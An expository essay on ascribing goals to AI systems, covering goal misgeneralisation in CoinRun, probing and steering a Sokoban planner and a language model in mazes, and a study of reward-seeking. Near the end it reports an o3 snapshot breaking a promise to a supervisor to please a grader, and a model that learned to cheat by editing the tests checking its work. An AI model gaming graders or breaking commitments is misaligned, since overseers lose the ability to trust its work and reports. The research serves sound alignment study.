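Two observers can agree about everything a system has done and still ascribe goals to it that lead to different predictions about what it will do next. The standard example is a neural network that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall, and rewarded them only for reaching it. The networks learned to do this reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the figure still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

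On the training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the same moves, so more runs on those levels could not have distinguished between them. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the figure dies or gets stuck.

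"Planner" again means a process inside a system, not a mathematical map.

### Going right or going to the wall

The figure might also have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The figure reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "go right" predicted its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

The network's internals suggested the opposite. One part, the *critic*, estimates how much reward lies ahead, and training uses these estimates to improve the part that picks the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Anyone who took this estimate to be the network's goal would have wrongly predicted that the figure would stop at the wall. An internal quantity can look like a goal without producing the behaviour.

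Langosco and colleagues also tried the agent-or-device comparison of Orseau and colleagues on a small maze. One system kept going to the place where its target used to be. Its moves took about 20 bits to describe as an agent's and 43 as a device's, so the comparison correctly classified it as pursuing a goal. Another system had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Its moves took 104 bits to describe as an agent's and 100 as a device's. But the comparison also gave a probability of nearly 1 to an agent when the target was still in its usual place, which did not help predict what would happen when the target moved.

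More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, by contrast, networks trained with cheese near one corner kept heading for that corner unless the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

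*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a network can still have the wrong goal after training. Suppose one level in a thousand has its coin in an unusual place. A network that ignores coins then loses at most 0.1 per cent of the available reward on average, so training barely penalises it. The paper favours methods that look for the situations in which a network falls furthest short of the best possible score, and train on those. These can include the levels with unusually placed coins, where the network may lose the entire reward.

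### Does past success justify a prediction?

In 2021 Rohin Shah raised the general problem in response to a summary of Dennett's view written for AI researchers. People who warn about advanced AI argue that a system will do something it has never done before because it will be pursuing a goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, we still need a reason to expect the stance to work in circumstances nobody has observed. Shah thought this reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system's mechanism, trends across many systems, or the kinds of behaviour a training method tends to produce.

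The summary's author replied that we can require an ascription to predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. To meet this requirement, we have to make assumptions about how the system works and how training shaped it. The author thinks these assumptions explain why the intentional stance succeeds with a given system, but that the stance is still what we mean when we call the system an agent.

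If we accept the reply, we can keep the definition, but we also have to accept Shah's point about evidence. By the stricter standard, "it wants the coin" was never a correct description of the CoinRun network, but nobody could have learned this from the training levels.

The same thing can happen with a thermostat, which has no training. Suppose someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. At 19 degrees it closes its switch as before, but now the room gets colder. Predictions based on the goal of keeping the room at 21 degrees were right all winter and are now badly wrong, while the switching rule still predicts when the switch opens and closes.

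We can predict more if we assume that a model of the world guides the system's behaviour. Under that assumption, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. They regard these bounds as the theoretical limit of what we can infer about such agents from their behaviour alone.

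### Predicting preferences from training

Shah's suggestion to study training methods has had some success. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the networks again with a different object. They tested 108 networks in mazes that each contained two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that had never been training goals.

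For each network, they gave every object a score and treated the network as Boltzmann-rational, so it should choose the higher-scoring of two objects more reliably when the gap between their scores is larger.

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. For 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often. Training did not require such consistent preferences, so this is good evidence that an as-if goal can predict behaviour in new situations. However, the predictions depended on having seen the network's choices in other unfamiliar pairs.

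Predicting the preferences from the training history alone is harder. Brown and Young's model gives each colour and shape a value, adds the two to get an object's value, and simulates how training changes these values. Suppose, as a simplification, that networks learn a shape's value four times as fast as a colour's, and that training continues until the rewarded object is worth 1.

| Feature | Value after training on a red cross | Value after further training on a red ring |
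|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.64 |

Before the second round, a red ring is already worth 0.2 because it is red. Training has to add only 0.8, a fifth of it to red and the rest to the ring shape. After that, a blue cross is worth more than a blue ring, even though the latest training rewarded only rings. The ring shape also gained less than it would have if red had started with no value. Brown and Young saw both effects in the real networks.

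The full model uses 57 fitted parameters to describe 298 networks, including some that trained with distracting objects in the maze. When the researchers fitted it only to networks with one round of training, it predicted the preferences of networks with two rounds better than any alternative they tried, including a model based only on the most recent goal. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well.

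Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not in shape, in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Brown and Young, however, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. All of these networks had the same design, and the result may not transfer to other designs.

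Brown and Young predict choices without looking inside the networks, so their results support ascribing an as-if goal to a network but don't show whether it contains a planner.

### Ngo's case for studying cognition

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that with unfamiliar systems we have to study their cognition, meaning how they process information and arrive at their actions. The intentional stance works on people because we already know roughly what they want, but we have no comparable knowledge of a neural network with a trillion parameters. A system can also pursue a goal without taking the best actions for it, so its behaviour may not reveal the goal.

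Ngo separates what designers or evolution selected a system to do well from what the system itself aims at. Evolution gave ants the instincts that keep a colony going, but an ant can follow them without having the colony's survival as its goal. He suggests that a system has goals of its own to the extent that it:

- understands that it is part of the world and affects it
- considers many possible plans, including long ones
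- chooses between plans by their outcomes
- takes distant and long-term effects into account
- acts as a unit, without internal conflict
- revises its plans when circumstances change

Each of these is a matter of degree. A satnav that directs drivers around traffic jams chooses routes by their outcomes to a limited extent, and a calculator probably does none of these things.

Ngo also argues that a goal depends on the concepts a system has, and extends to new situations in the same way as those concepts do. We would therefore want to know whether the CoinRun network distinguishes a coin from the place where coins usually are. Ngo's list sets out what to look for, but not how to recognise a plan in a neural network's activity.

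### Does reaching a goal require a planner?

We might be able to infer from what a system achieves that it contains a planner. Suppose a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states. Wentworth's *agent-like structure problem* is to prove or disprove that such a system almost certainly contains a model of the world and a search process, meaning a fairly separate part that receives a problem and returns a plan. The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that a system behaves as if it had these parts.

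Many proposed counterexamples fail because they are not robust. A virus can make a whole population cough without planning anything, but a vaccine can stop it. A thermostat can keep a room warm in bad weather, but not if people are determined to cool the room. Natural selection is a harder case because it repeatedly gets around obstacles, and it is unclear whether anything in the process counts as a model or a search.

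A program can also blur the two parts together. Suppose one program builds a model of the world and then uses it to plan. Another could repeatedly make a rough model, use it to improve its plan slightly, and throw the model away. The second program should eventually arrive at the same plan without ever storing an overall model of the world. It needs more computation, so a theorem might still hold for efficient systems. The theorem would also need that restriction to exclude Block's conversation machine, which has no planner.

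*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent takes goals as input and reaches them with a limited failure rate, an algorithm can recover a model of the environment from the agent's policy. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent handles goals with more successive parts. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

The algorithm uses only the policy, so it would recover the same model from a lookup table with that policy. The theorem therefore shows that a capable agent's policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent has a separate model or a planner that uses one.

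### A planner in a Sokoban network

Researchers have to look inside a particular system to find a planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure pushes four boxes onto four targets. The figure cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's design includes no model of the puzzle and no search procedure. It learned from 250 million steps of play.

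Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They began with *probes*, simple classifiers used to test whether a particular piece of information can be read from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, they tried to read whether the figure would later step onto it, and from which side. They also tried to read whether the figure would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

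A probe might compute the answers even if the network has not. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did much worse. The network's activity therefore contains information about its future moves, but this does not yet show that the network uses the information.

The researchers mapped the decoded moves and saw routes growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it because the short one was impossible. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the figure wait five steps before its first move. Plans also formed on boards unlike any in training, such as those with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared.

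The researchers then changed the network's plans. They designed 200 puzzles in which the figure could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be moved along either. The network normally chose the short route. They added to its activity one pattern that the probes associated with never using the short route and another associated with setting off along the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of similar strength.

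| Layer changed | Figure takes long route: probe's pattern | Figure takes long route: random pattern | Box takes long route: probe's pattern | Box takes long route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A probe can decode information that the network never uses. These interventions rule that out, because changing the decoded plan changed the route as the researchers had predicted. Together with the way the plans develop, this is strong evidence that the network plans. The claim that it evaluates its plans has the weakest support, since it rests mostly on individual examples.

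The experiments reveal less about the network's goal. The interventions changed the route, but the figure still pushed every box onto a target. The network's goal may be to get boxes onto targets, or it may be something that always coincided with this in training, as going right coincided with reaching the coin.

### Probing a language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies similar methods to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model reads a maze as text and chooses one move at a time towards a goal square. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the maze, or swapped the start and the goal.

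The ascribed goal predicted the model's behaviour less well when the maze contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and in 75 per cent of its mistakes it moved towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that it learned from the games in its training data to associate keys with progress.

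They also trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probes placed the model and the goal on average within two squares of their true positions, but reproduced the walls poorly. The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map about 82 per cent of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that some mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than the lack of a goal. But in an open maze two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some of these matches would occur by chance. In most conditions the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one.

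Another test used probes to read the model's next ten moves. After the model had finished its written reasoning, the best probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time. No probe got all of the next five moves right in more than about 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied in its internal activity from a run in which its position or the goal was different. Copying one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, even at the points where the probes had decoded the map. Copying every layer did change the move, provided this was done at the maze text or just before the answer. In a control where both mazes called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

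Copying the activations of every layer at the text of the maze is almost the same as giving the model a different maze. The successful interventions therefore confirm that the model's moves depend on the maze, but they don't identify a part of the model that represents the goal or compares routes. The study supports ascribing an as-if goal to the model, with the key as an exception. It also shows that information about the maze and the next few moves can be decoded from the model, but not that the model has a planner.

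### Changing beliefs to separate two goals

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model according to a *grader*, usually an automatic process that scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals produce the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals by changing what the model believes about the grader.

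Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the description as a test. The researchers instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If the first copy writes more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

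The documents have to show two parties disagreeing, because a model may otherwise assume that they agree. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it started using comprehensions.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three kinds of task, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

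The researchers then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's choices increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, the leadership and EU law changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

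| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If we had seen only the late snapshot that believed the grader rewards honesty, we might have concluded that it wanted to be honest. That goal predicts the other copy's behaviour badly, whereas the goal of satisfying the grader predicts what both copies do.

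The method also gave the expected result for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. This version had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked its work. When the researchers varied which style the grader preferred, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original model.

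These experiments are evidence of an as-if goal that still predicts the model's behaviour when its beliefs change. They don't show that the model plans, because a simple habit of following whatever it has learned about graders could produce the same results. They also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

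The interpretation assumes that the documents changed the models' beliefs but not their goals. If the documents also made the models care more about the grader, the difference between the copies would be misleading. The behaviour cannot confirm this assumption, just as it could not separate a planner from a reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. However, the effect of documents about the other parties, written in the same style, did not grow similarly, so later snapshots were not just more responsive to documents in general. The evidence that the effect grew during training comes from a single run of one model.

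### A test that a lookup table would fail

A chess program that searches for its moves and a program that looks them up in a table will play the same moves in every game if they have the same policy. Suppose we change the rules so that a bishop can move at most three squares. If we edit the few lines of the searching program that list a bishop's legal moves, it will look for good moves under the new rules, even in positions that nobody has analysed. The table program would keep playing by the old rules until we recalculated its stored moves for trillions of positions.

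We can test whether a system is a planner by changing the part that we believe represents its goal or the effects of its actions, then checking whether we can predict how its behaviour changes in many situations it has never met. A planner passes because it uses that part whenever it compares actions, while a lookup table fails because it has only separate entries and no such part to change. Putting a system in unfamiliar situations without changing anything inside it is a weaker test, since a large enough table could already have an entry for each of them.

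A digital thermostat passes only the part of the test that concerns its goal, because we can change its stored target. But no part of it represents what its switch does, so we can't give it the information that the switch now controls an air conditioner. A planner with this information would turn the air conditioner on when the room was too warm and leave it off when it was cold.

The Sokoban network comes closer than the language models to passing the full test, because editing its plan changed its route as predicted. But the researchers edited the plan directly. To pass, the network would also have to work out new routes by itself after someone changed which squares it represents as targets.
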